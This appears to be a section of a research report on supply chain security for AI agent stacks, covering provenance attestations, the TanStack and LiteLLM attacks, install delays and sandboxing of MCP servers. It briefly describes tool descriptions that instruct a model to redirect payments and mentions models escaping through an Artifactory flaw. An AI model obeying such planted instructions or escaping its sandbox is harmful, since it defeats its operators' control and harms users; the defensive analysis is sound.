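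Hao and Tan tested the Semantic MCP-BOM on six servers they had built, three with deliberate mistakes and three safer versions of the same servers. They checked each server for four kinds of mistake, such as leaving a dangerous input unchecked. This gave 24 cases, half of which contained the mistake. A list of components alone identified none of the 12 mistakes. The Semantic MCP-BOM identified all 12, but it also raised false alarms in 9 of the 12 cases without a mistake, so only 57% of its warnings were right.

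A static record doesn't reliably show two other kinds of mistake: passing sensitive data from one tool to another, and letting text in an image control where a tool sends something. The record can show that a server makes these mistakes possible, but only a trace of an actual run can show that they happened. Hao and Tan therefore allow such traces as an optional part of the record.

They also use the record to calculate a score for the risk that remains after a server's protections:

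residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)

Exposure is a weighted count of the sensitive things a server can do, and control coverage is the share of them that its protections address. When Hao and Tan added protections to the document server, its exposure stayed at 18 but its coverage rose from 0.125 to 0.7, so its residual risk fell from 15.75 to 5.4.

Attacks on that server nevertheless succeeded in 25.0% of runs, up from 8.3%. The test was small, and attacks succeeded less often on the other two servers. The result still shows that a better score doesn't guarantee a safer agent, because the score measures the server's protections, not how the model behaves. Hao and Tan also chose the weights by hand and tested only older OpenAI models, so the attack rates may not apply to current ones.

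A company could compare old and new records to detect when a server's tool descriptions change after approval, even if the server is remote. But the company would have to rely on the operator's account of the checks and logs inside a remote server.

The format would probably not have caught postmark-mcp, because the package could start copying emails to its developer without changing its tool's description or inputs. An ordinary SBOM would have shown the new version number, but not that this version was malicious.

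## What would SLSA have stopped?

An SBOM can show that the support agent contains url-parser 2.4.7, but not whether the genuine project made that file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is meant to let users check a file's origin before running it. It grades how well a project protects its builds and records where each file came from. How much this would have helped in 2026 depends mostly on whether the attackers published from inside or outside a project's release pipeline.

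### Tracks and levels

The current specification is version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November 2025. Its Build track covers how a platform turns source code into a package, and its Source track, new in this version, covers how people write, review and manage the code. Two more tracks, for build environments and for dependencies, are in development.

SLSA's *Build* defines four levels for the Build track:

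| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes, but the record is easy to forge |
| L2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A platform that also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps | Tampering during the build |

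At Build L2, an attacker who gets code into a build may be able to influence what the platform records and signs. Build L3 is supposed to make that very difficult. Before version 1.0, SLSA had a single scale from 1 to 4, so "SLSA 3" in an old document does not mean Build L3.

Level 2 of SLSA's Source track requires a reliable history of changes. Level 3 also requires the project to continuously enforce technical controls, such as blocking unreviewed changes to the main branch.

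### What an installer has to check

The signed record is a provenance attestation. For the invented url-parser 2.4.6, it might contain this information:

```
File           url-parser 2.4.6, identified by its hash
Source         github.com/example/url-parser, main branch
Workflow       the project's release workflow
Built on       GitHub's hosted build machines
Signed by      the build platform
```

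SLSA's verification guidance, also in its *Build* pages, warns that "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". The installer's software should first check that the signature is valid, that the hash matches the downloaded file, and that the user trusts the platform that built it. It should then compare the rest of the attestation with what the user expects for that package, including the source repository and build settings.

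The comparison matters because anyone can get a valid attestation. Suppose the thief who stole the url-parser maintainer's password builds the hostile version 2.4.7 in a new GitHub repository. The platform signs an attestation that correctly names the thief's repository. A tool that only checks whether a valid attestation exists will accept the file, while one that also requires the repository to be `example/url-parser` will reject it.

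Someone has to supply that expectation. A user can accept the first version of a package and raise an alarm if a later version comes from a different source, although this will cause a false alarm when a project moves to a new repository. The developers can also publish the expected values. In the Go programming language, a package's name is the location of its source, so anyone who knows the name knows which source to expect.

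The user, the registry, or an independent monitor that publishes its results can make the comparison. SLSA recommends checking at the registry wherever possible, because that protects everyone who downloads from it.

To check the whole support agent, a company would need expectations for all thirteen packages, and some transitive dependencies would probably have no attestation. SLSA makes checking dependencies optional. It also offers a shortcut, in which a verifier the company trusts checks many attestations and publishes one signed summary.

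SLSA's guidance assumes an attacker who can start a build and publish to the registry, but who can't write to the source repository and has no insider access. It also doesn't yet cover packages with misleading names. The developer of postmark-mcp could have produced a valid attestation for the version that copied emails, because that version would have come from the usual repository.

### Trusted publishing

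Trusted publishing controls who may upload a release. A maintainer specifies in the registry which repository and workflow (a set of automated steps) may publish a package. When the workflow runs, the build platform issues it a signed identity token. If the token matches the maintainer's settings, the registry returns a credential that expires within minutes.

npm made trusted publishing generally available in July 2025. GitHub (2025), which owns npm, explained that releases published this way get a provenance attestation automatically unless the maintainer opts out. The two features do different jobs. Trusted publishing lets the registry decide whether to accept an upload, and the attestation lets users check the file's origin afterwards.

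SLSA doesn't help if an attacker controls the release workflow, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed. An attacker can sometimes publish a release just by getting code to run inside the workflow.

### The attack on TanStack

On 11 May 2026 an attacker did this to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages appeared on npm. The best known package gets about 12.7 million downloads a week.

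Tanner Linsley wrote TanStack's own account of the attack, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*. Linsley identifies three controls that failed:

- An automated workflow ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with access meant for trusted code.
- That workflow shared a cache of stored packages with the release workflow, so an outsider's code could affect a release.
- Code running in the release job could obtain the token that identified the workflow to npm.

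The attack needed all three. The first workflow's author had tried to limit the untrusted part to read-only access, but the restriction didn't apply to the cache.

The attacker did not need an npm password. The advisory from GitHub (2026) confirms that the releases went through TanStack's own trusted publishing setup and that nobody had modified the release workflow. Each release had a valid attestation that listed the correct repository, workflow and branch.

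The malware broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow failed and skipped its publishing step, yet new releases appeared on npm anyway. This mismatch was the one sign of trouble, and TanStack had no alarm for it. An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50, half an hour after the first releases. Linsley considers the broken tests lucky, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

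TanStack also couldn't delete most of the releases, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that other packages depend on. TanStack marked the releases as deprecated and had to ask npm to take them down, so they stayed available for longer. When Linsley wrote the account, TanStack did not know how many people had downloaded them.

heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack acknowledged it had been careless, since GitHub had warned about this kind of workflow for years. TanStack removed the unsafe trigger, switched off the caches and pinned the outside tools in its workflows to exact versions.

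GitHub has since changed its build service so that workflows started by untrusted events can only read the cache (Ose and Steindler, 2026, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*). That fixes the second failure for other projects too. Linsley had also complained that nobody reviews individual releases under trusted publishing. npm now lets maintainers hold a release until someone approves it. Since September, nobody has been able to approve a held release until npm finishes scanning it for malware (GitHub, 2026, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*).

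### Where the worm spread

Like the later MemOS malware, the TanStack malware was a worm that stole credentials and tried to infect the victim's other packages. Researchers call this wave of attacks Mini Shai-Hulud, after an earlier npm worm. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that by the next day, security companies had counted at least 169 affected packages and 373 malicious versions on npm and PyPI. The companies' counts differed and were still changing.

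Several of the infected packages are used in agent stacks. They include guardrails-ai, the checking library that some operators may run inside the orchestrator's process. The worm also infected the npm and PyPI packages that developers use to call Mistral AI's models. NewMaxx lists 65 packages from the automation company UiPath and one from the search project OpenSearch, and heise adds packages from Ant Group's AntV project. NewMaxx attributes the wave to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM.

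The attack compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and gave the attackers access to internal source code repositories, according to Security Unlocked. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, received a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the attackers had reached only the company's GitHub environment and not its customers' production systems. Grafana Labs hired Mandiant for an independent audit.

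Attackers can use source code to mount further attacks. In October, someone used access to LiteLLM's repositories to publish malware. A breach that never reaches customers' systems may still put customers at risk later if any of the stolen credentials allow changes to a release.

### Did the attestations fail?

Many security companies concluded that provenance had failed. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* describes a trust signal that "worked perfectly" while "signing the attack", and calls the incident the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. AppSec Santa (2026) makes the more precise criticism that an attestation proves which workflow produced a package, but not that the workflow was free of malicious code.

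The packages' attestations had valid signatures, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build L2, which doesn't require builds to be isolated from one another. Several reports also said that the attestations met L3, the highest level, an error the framework's maintainers corrected in SLSA (2026). L3 forbids one build from putting false entries in a cache that another build uses, and it keeps the signing identity out of the build's reach. The maintainers argue that a platform meeting those requirements would have prevented this attack.

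That argument is convincing, because the attack depended on both the shared cache and the exposed token, and L3 rules out both. But L3 wouldn't have made the first workflow safe. The maintainers acknowledge that such a workflow can lead to other attacks, including the theft of publishing credentials, and that SLSA doesn't cover how a project configures its workflows.

At L2, users have to trust every developer who can influence the pipeline. GitHub's current route to L3 requires developers to use a shared workflow that they can't alter for each build, so users still have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

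The critics and the maintainers mostly agree on what happened. The maintainers wrote that "a signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one", and they are right that L2 never guaranteed protection against tampering during a build. But if several security reports confused L2 with L3, ordinary users who see a verified provenance mark on a package page are unlikely to know which guarantee it carries.

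### When the attestation contained a warning

Three weeks after the TanStack attack, someone compromised a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and published another credential-stealing worm in more than 30 of the company's npm packages. The infected packages also had valid attestations, and npm's trusted publishing accepted them.

This time the attestations contained a clue, because they accurately recorded the branch the attacker published from. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that this was a throwaway branch and that the attacker never touched the protected main branch. Trusted publishing checked the name of the workflow file but not the branch, and nobody compared the branch in the attestations with what a normal release would show.

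Provenance could have helped users in the Red Hat attack, but they needed a tool that expected releases to come from the main branch. Such a tool could have rejected the Red Hat packages, but that expectation was missing. The same tool would have accepted the TanStack packages, because their attestations named the main branch.

Attackers have continued to publish malware with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September the security company CloudSEK linked another such npm package to the GHAPPIER campaign.

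### Four attacks and one check

Suppose a careful user had checked every new release for a valid attestation and compared the attestation with the project's usual repository, workflow and branch. The table shows the result of this check for the two LiteLLM attacks, the November attack on Microsoft's agent-framework and the TanStack attack.

| Malicious release | Did it have an attestation? | What did the attestation record? | Would the check have failed? |
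|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Probably not | Nothing to read | Yes, but earlier clean releases would probably have failed too |
| LiteLLM, October | Probably | LiteLLM's own pipeline, and probably its own release repository | Probably not |
| agent-framework, November | No | Nothing to read | Yes, but so would the last clean release |
| TanStack, May | Yes | The correct repository, workflow and branch | No |

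In the March attack on LiteLLM, the attackers used a stolen token to upload files from outside the project's pipeline. LiteLLM announced only after the attack that it was adding SLSA provenance, so its earlier releases probably had no attestations either. In that case, a user who required an attestation could not have installed any of those releases, and a user who checked whether attestations had disappeared between releases would have seen no change.

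If LiteLLM had attested every release before March, a release without an attestation would have stood out, and users' tools could have blocked it automatically. But the attackers' tampered scanner was already running in LiteLLM's pipeline, so at L2 they might still have been able to get a genuine attestation from inside, as the TanStack attacker did. L3 would have made that much harder.

In October, an attacker controlled LiteLLM's official pipeline. *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026) summarises LiteLLM's report that the attacker pointed the pipeline at a look-alike repository and that the pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious code.

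Whether a check would have failed depends on which repository the attestation named, and Neely does not say which it was. An attestation from GitHub's build service normally names the repository whose workflow ran, even if that workflow fetches code from somewhere else. If LiteLLM's attestation followed this pattern, it named LiteLLM's release repository and looked normal. If it named the look-alike, a user who compared the full name with the expected one would have caught the attack, but a user who only glanced at the name might have missed it.

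Checking the build's settings might also have exposed the attack. Users following SLSA are supposed to compare a build's settings with the expected ones and reject any they don't recognise. If the look-alike's address appeared among the build's settings, a strict tool would have flagged it. If the attacker had instead written the address into the workflow itself, the settings could have looked normal.

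Build L3 would not have solved this problem, because it protects a build from outside interference, and here the attacker could change what the pipeline was supposed to do. SLSA's verification guidance also assumes an attacker who can't write to the source repository, but this one could, using the owner's stolen token.

The Source track is more relevant because the attacker switched off a restriction on LiteLLM's release repository, and a Source Level 3 record is supposed to show whether such controls stayed in force. A user who required that record might have noticed the gap. But the attacker had tokens for two engineers and could have used them to make some reviews look genuine. Source attestations are also much newer than build attestations, and I found no sign that LiteLLM published them.

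The malicious agent-framework release in November had no attestation, but neither did the last clean one, so users had no reason to see its absence as a warning. SLSA could probably have helped most easily in this case. If Microsoft had attested its earlier releases, and users or PyPI had required the same of new ones, uploading files built elsewhere would not have been enough. The attacker would also have needed to get into Microsoft's build system.

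In the TanStack case in May, every field that the user compared would have matched. Requiring L3 would have meant rejecting TanStack's clean releases too, since npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2. SLSA's maintainers suggest an alarm for packages published by a workflow that ended in failure, but the usual tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the workflow succeeded.

An independent rebuild, in which someone else compiles the public source code on separate machines and compares the result with the published package, might have exposed all four attacks. In the March and November attacks, the malicious files didn't match the public source. A rebuild of TanStack on other machines would not have used its poisoned cache. The October release would probably have differed from a rebuild of LiteLLM's real repository. The comparison works only if the same source reliably produces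 the same file, and it protects only users who wait for the result.

### The flaw in npm's trusted publishing

An attacker could have used trusted publishing without breaking into a project's pipeline or stealing a credential. In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed that npm had identified trusted repositories by name rather than by the permanent number GitHub gives each one. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, an outsider could sometimes register the old name and inherit its right to publish.

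*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. Bloom tested the attack only on its own package and repositories, and it is unknown whether criminals ever used it.

The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the flaw affected only repositories where maintainers had set up trusted publishing but had never used it to release a version of the package. After the first successful release, npm tied the permission to the permanent number.

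A malicious release published this way would have carried a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. That repository would have had the maintainer's old repository name, so a user who expected that name would have accepted the release. Checking the repository's permanent number would have revealed the change, but only if the user had recorded the original number.

Bloom reported the problem on 6 June and GitHub confirmed it three days later, but GitHub did not announce a fix until 2 October. A new trusted publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish a release. This removes most of the opportunity to exploit the problem, because unused arrangements no longer stay open for years. GitHub did not make clear in its statement to Zorz whether the fix also tied permanent numbers to older arrangements that had already been used to publish.

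### How many packages have attestations, and who checks them?

There seems to be no good current count of how many packages publish attestations or how many installers verify them. The number of projects that have set up trusted publishing would be a poor substitute, because Bloom's 1,500 packages had set it up without publishing from the chosen repository, and maintainers who do use it can opt out of provenance.

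The evidence on whether organisations check attestations is also indirect. SLSA's maintainers write that few organisations can verify every attestation in their dependency trees. In the Red Hat attack, the attestations for more than 30 packages from a large company listed an unusual branch, and Proulx found that nobody had checked it.

Agents make manual checking even less realistic. Using data from dozens of organisations, Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies. An employee won't compare 350 attestations with the expected repositories, so the registry or the installer would have to make that comparison before the agent runs the code.

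## Which measures reduce the exposure, and what do they cost?

A company can set its installers to reject new or altered files, and it can limit what a compromised program could steal. Most of these measures are easy to switch on. The bigger drawback comes later, because a control that blocks a malicious release can also block a security fix.

### Pinning by hash

pip, the standard Python installer, has a mode that stops an installation if any package in the dependency tree lacks a matching hash. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends it for packages as sensitive as a gateway.

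Hash pinning would have helped most with Trivy, the scanner that attackers used to get into LiteLLM's release pipeline in March. *Dependency cooldowns* distinguishes this compromise from the others that month because the attackers overwrote existing versions. A project that requested an existing version by number could therefore still receive the tampered tool. LiteLLM's pipeline did not pin Trivy at all. If it had pinned the hash of a clean copy, the attackers would have needed another way to get LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

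The hash has to come from a clean file, and after an attack it is hard to be sure which files are clean. LiteLLM addressed this in March by publishing the hashes of the releases it had audited.

Packages that a skill's scripts install also need to be pinned to specific versions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January demonstration by SafeDep's researchers, in which a skill's script requested a package without specifying a version. When a reviewer examined the skill, the package was harmless or did not exist yet. An attacker could later publish a malicious version, and the script would fetch it even though the skill had not changed. Pinning the package would prevent this and take the skill's author almost no effort.

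The main drawback of pinning versions is slower fixes. ReversingLabs quotes Vishal Agarwal, chief technology officer of Averlo, as saying that patching fast and pinning tight are "in structural conflict". For example, users who stayed on LiteLLM 1.82.6 to avoid the March malware were using a version that turned out to have a serious flaw. Someone also has to keep updating the pins, and a developer who does so at the wrong moment can pin a malicious release.

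### Waiting before installing new releases

A waiting period reduces that last risk by making the installer choose the newest version that has reached a set age. In the url-parser example, a developer refreshed the lock file at 11:30 on Tuesday, 90 minutes after the hostile version 2.4.7 appeared. With a one-day wait, the installer would have chosen 2.4.6 again. The registry removed 2.4.7 before it was a day old.

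The longest a user can remain exposed is easy to calculate:

remaining exposure = exposure window − waiting period, or zero if the wait is longer

The table shows this for four attacks from 2026 and for postmark-mcp, the MCP server that copied its users' emails. The figure for guardrails-ai, the checking library infected in May, comes from Vulners.

| Malicious release | Exposure window | Left after a one-day wait | Left after a seven-day wait |
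|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM on PyPI, March | 2 h 32 min | None | None |
| guardrails-ai, May | About 2 h | None | None |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October | About 1 h 44 min | None | None |
| agent-framework, November | 45 to 55 min | None | None |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | About 9 days | About 8 days | About 2 days |

A one-day wait would have covered all four of the 2026 attacks, since the longest window was about a tenth of a day. The disagreement over the March attack doesn't affect this. NHS Digital, for example, says PyPI quarantined the releases at 13:38 UTC, which would make that window almost three hours long.

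In the postmark-mcp figure, the window is assumed to have ended on 26 September, when the package was added to a public malware database. A user with a seven-day wait would have received the malicious version on 24 September. The MemOS releases of September 2026 may also have still been available after a one-day wait, because the public reports show only that the registries removed them within about five days.

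Wider surveys differ on how many attacks would have been blocked by waiting a week before installing new releases. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff, who examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight (80%) had exposure windows of less than a week. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* (daniakash.pages.dev) covers 21 well-known incidents and estimates that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11 (52%) and shortened the exposure in two more. It would not have helped with the SolarWinds attack, which went unnoticed for about nine months. Both samples were hand-picked, so neither percentage is a reliable success rate.

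Waiting also works only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime, which depends partly on scanners and partly on other people who don't wait. SafeDep's scanner flagged both agent-framework releases within half an hour, without needing anyone to install them first. But according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy noted that people discovered the March LiteLLM malware only because a bug in it crashed a machine. If everybody had waited a day before installing that release, the crash might have come a day later.

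A waiting period for new releases has become easy to set up. *Package managers need to cool down* reports that the main Python installers and npm all support one. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates to developers, now waits three days by default. That setting applies only to Dependabot's proposals, so a developer or agent that runs an installer directly can still get a release that is ten minutes old.

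Few projects chose a waiting period before it became the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Only 135 (9%) turned on a waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026, and seven days was the most common choice. Projects that did so purely for security were often reacting to a warning from an automated checker, which suggests that defaults and reminders matter more than the details of the feature.

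A waiting period for packages may not cover everything else in the agent stack. For example, pip's settings would not have stopped a server from downloading October's malicious LiteLLM image, and they don't apply to skill marketplaces or remote MCP servers.

### Does waiting leave known flaws open?

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a delay holds back urgent fixes as well as attackers' releases. Sonatype, which sells supply chain security software, accepts a short wait as a fallback but not as the basis of a security programme. *YUL* (2026) adds that coding agents can install outdated packages, and that a waiting period keeps a project on them for longer.

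Several tools therefore exempt security fixes from the wait. Dependabot skips it when an update fixes a published vulnerability. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts it if the installed version has a security advisory against it.

These exemptions depend on an advisory, and LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers no longer wait for one. They can give an AI model the changes in a new release and ask it which vulnerabilities the release fixes. LiteLLM now assumes that attacks begin when a fix becomes public, even if nobody has announced what it fixes. An installer would treat a release without an advisory as an ordinary update and make the user wait for the fix.

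The argument is plausible, but LiteLLM gives no example of anyone attacking its users this way within a day. The closest case involves Langflow, a tool for building agents. Claw Times, a minor news site, cites a report from the security company Sysdig that attackers were exploiting a Langflow flaw 20 hours after its advisory appeared. If the fix and the advisory came out together, a strict one-day wait would have delivered the fix four hours too late.

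Most projects take far longer than a day to install fixes anyway. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt security releases. The median was 10.4 days for projects that had asked Dependabot to propose every new version, and 73.2 days for those that used its security updates, which arrive only after an advisory. If every update in the faster group were delayed by the full waiting period, a one-day wait would raise the median to 11.4 days and a seven-day wait would raise it to 17.4 days, a more serious delay. The faster projects may also have been more diligent in other ways, so Dependabot's settings may not explain the whole difference.

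For most packages, a one-day wait therefore seems to add little to the delays that already exist. A gateway that strangers can reach over the internet is the hardest case, because it attracts both kinds of attack. Its operator probably needs a waiting period and a person who reads the release notes and can override the wait. Datadog Security Labs points out that waiting does nothing about accidental flaws in versions people already use, so someone has to watch for those in any case.

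### LiteLLM's private registry

LiteLLM has tried to give customers a fix before attackers can study it. On 6 October it finished fixing a critical flaw that affected only gateways with an enterprise licence. An outsider who could reach such a gateway could become its administrator and, in some configurations, run code on its machine. That day LiteLLM set up a private registry for enterprise customers, and it did not release the fix publicly until 27 October.

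This required LiteLLM's engineers to build, test and publish every release twice, once for each registry. LiteLLM was also adding fixes to more of its older versions at the time, and for three weeks its release engineers did little else. Finding every affected customer and making sure they had updated was even harder and extended the secrecy by a week. LiteLLM considers this workload unsustainable and plans to replace the temporary registry with a permanent one. It is still working out how to include people who use the free version.

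The 21 October attack happened during this pilot, in a week when LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule to release fixes more often. LiteLLM has not linked the attack to the relaxed rule, but the change shows how the need for more frequent releases can lead a project to relax the controls that protect them.

### Private mirrors

A private mirror is a company's own package server, which its installers use instead of PyPI or npm. If the mirror has a list of approved versions, installers can download only those. Such a mirror would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM and agent-framework releases unless someone had approved them. It also protects agents from malware published under package names that models hallucinate, because those names wouldn't be on the list.

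These measures mostly take up people's time. Agents install about 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, and reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 58 hours. The real figure per developer would be lower because developers use many of the same packages, but agents would still often have to stop and wait for approval. A company can reduce the work by having the mirror apply a waiting period automatically. The Ruby package server gem.coop offers an optional 48-hour delay on new releases, which requires no change to the user's own tools.

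A mirror without a list of approved versions can prolong an attack by supplying malware after the public registry has removed it. Taylor warns agent-framework users that PyPI's removal of the malicious releases did not delete the copies in companies' mirrors and caches. A mirror also adds software that an attacker can exploit, as OpenAI found when its models escaped through a flaw in Artifactory.

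Errico and colleagues propose a private MCP server registry that repeats the full security review whenever a server changes. They say this prevents attacks in which a server turns malicious after approval. It works only if the reviewer spots the malicious change, which was a single line in postmark-mcp.

### Fewer dependencies

In May, during the wave of attacks that hit TanStack, the group TeamPCP published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python package for calling Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM, a gateway for more than 100 model providers, was unaffected because it doesn't install or import that package. It sends its requests to Mistral directly with httpx, a general-purpose library for web requests.

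LiteLLM does the same for other providers, so compromising one provider's package doesn't automatically compromise every gateway. However, its developers have to write and maintain the code for each provider themselves, including code that the provider would otherwise update. All of this code also relies on httpx, so a malicious httpx release would reach all of it at once.

Removing a package from the code does not always stop its malware from running if the package stays on the disk. The mistralai malware ran only when a program imported the package, but the malware in LiteLLM and agent-framework ran whenever Python started.

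OpenClaw's package cuts give an idea of how much a project can reduce its exposure. At the invented risk of one in a thousand per package, the yearly chance of receiving malware would fall from about 48% for its February release to 27% for its development version, which has fewer packages.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

The attacker who broke into LiteLLM in October used a key that had leaked 136 days earlier. A key valid for only 30 days would have expired at least 106 days before the break-in.

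Many companies give all their staff the same key for an MCP server. Errico and colleagues point out that replacing the key then means changing every employee's settings, and that the logs show every action under one identity. They recommend that each user log in separately with only the permissions that person needs, so the company can cut off one account without disturbing the rest.

Many servers, however, don't support such fine distinctions. GitHub's official MCP server offers more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files, and most hosts give users no easy way to switch off the ones they don't need. Snowflake's server accepts any database query the agent writes. Errico and colleagues suggest replacing such general tools with specific ones, such as a tool that returns the revenue for a given month. Specific tools are much safer, but the company has to build and maintain each one.

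Short token lifetimes protect against a thief who tries to use a stolen token later, but not against malware that is still running and can request new tokens, as the agent-framework malware tried to do.

### Outbound network limits

According to Read, the same malware sent everything it stole to one fixed address and had no alternative if that failed. On a server that could connect only to approved addresses, the stolen credentials would probably never have reached the attacker. The company would still have had to replace them, because it could not have been certain that the attacker didn't have them.

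A better-prepared attacker could send data through a service that the company already permits, as the developer of postmark-mcp did.

A network limit is easiest to maintain for a program with a narrow job. The exchange-rate server in the earlier example needs to contact only one address. A build server may need several registries and code repositories, and a coding agent that looks up documentation may need a large part of the web. Blocking an address the program needs breaks something, and staff under pressure may respond by allowing all addresses.

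### A separate sandbox for each tool server

Errico and colleagues recommend running every MCP server in its own container or virtual machine. By default, each server should have read-only access to files, connect only to approved addresses, and receive none of the host machine's credentials. Under this setup, if the support agent's ticket server became malicious, it would have its own login but not the file server's.

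Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, built and tested a system of this kind, which works much like Android app permissions. Each MCP server comes with a manifest, a short file listing the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves the details, for example one folder and one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a Docker container that blocks all other access. The server needs no changes.

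Few developers would write manifests for a system that hardly anyone uses yet, so Bühler and colleagues had OpenAI models write them, for less than $100, from the source code of 296 popular servers. Of these servers, 83% needed network access, 74% needed to read files and 49% needed to write files.

They then sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers. About three-quarters never replied, 17 developers accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is therefore based on 17 acceptances out of 21 clear answers, and the developers who did not reply might have judged differently.

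In a more thorough check, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand. The automatic manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 permissions, or 96.4%. This figure overstates how well the automatic method works, because most servers don't need a camera or a microphone, and each of those easy decisions counts as a success. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most of the mistakes were of the safer kind, since 23 of the 29 left out a permission. A missing permission stops a server from working properly until someone notices, whereas an extra one could go unnoticed and help an attacker.

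AgentBound was tested on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It blocked all the attacks on eight servers and some of the attacks on a ninth. For example, it stopped a fake map server from sending requests to an address that wasn't on its list. The five failures included a database attack that used access the server legitimately needed, and a tool description with instructions for the model to redirect a cryptocurrency payment. AgentBound controls which resources a server can use but can't detect misuse of the resources it allows, so it would almost certainly have let postmark-mcp copy emails.

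The container slows a server only slightly. It added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to start-up, depending on the server and the machine. After that, common operations such as reading a file took less than a millisecond longer on average. An agent usually waits far longer for each reply from the model. These measurements exclude the time needed to download and install the server.

Installation is also a weak point. AgentBound needs the network to download the server's package, so it installs the package inside the container before turning on the network restrictions. A malicious package that runs code during installation could therefore contact any address. It could not read the rest of the user's disk, but it might be able to send out whatever the container already held, such as the server's key. Building the container in advance, without any secrets, would avoid this but add a step to each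 update.

The network rules are also fairly coarse. AgentBound looks up the IP address of each approved website once and then allows connections to that address. Many websites can share an address, so approving one site may allow others. AgentBound also relies on Docker and the Linux kernel, so a flaw like those in runc could let a server escape its container. AgentBound doesn't control remote servers.

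Users could weaken it too. Someone who has to approve a different folder every time the agent runs may eventually approve the whole disk. Bühler and colleagues had one tester give consent in their experiments, so they did not measure how ordinary users would behave.

### What official and community guidance asks for

Much of the official guidance is for software producers. In version 1.1 of its Secure Software Development Framework (2022), the US standards agency NIST asks them to protect their code and build systems and to check the components they reuse. CISA and its partners ask them for an accurate SBOM. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), through its SLSA project, asks for a trustworthy record of how each file was made. A company that downloads its agent stack benefits only if its suppliers follow this advice and the company uses the information they provide.

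OpenSSF also publishes the Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework for organisations that use open-source packages. Its first level covers basics such as keeping local copies and an inventory of packages. At the highest level, organisations rebuild packages from source on their own systems, but most companies that would run a support agent lack the resources to do this.

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, counts tools and prompts as part of the supply chain, along with packages. It recommends pinning them, accepting them only from approved sources, and running sensitive agents in sandboxes. Sandboxes restrict what a component can do once it is running, which CISA's SBOM fields and SLSA's build levels don't.

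Advice on sandboxes also varies in strength. The Model Context Protocol project recommends one for local servers that users install with a click, while Errico and colleagues say that every server must have one. The difference makes sense because a protocol has to work on laptops without container software, and Errico and colleagues are writing for organisations with security staff. But since the protocol only recommends a sandbox, a host can follow its rules and still give an unknown server full access to an employee's files.

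A company could also pass a general AI audit despite that weakness. Errico and colleagues found in 2025 that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 focus on risks from models, such as bias and lack of transparency, and contain no specific controls for tools that an agent discovers while it runs. ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on threats to AI systems, was still a draft at the time but might eventually fill part of the gap.
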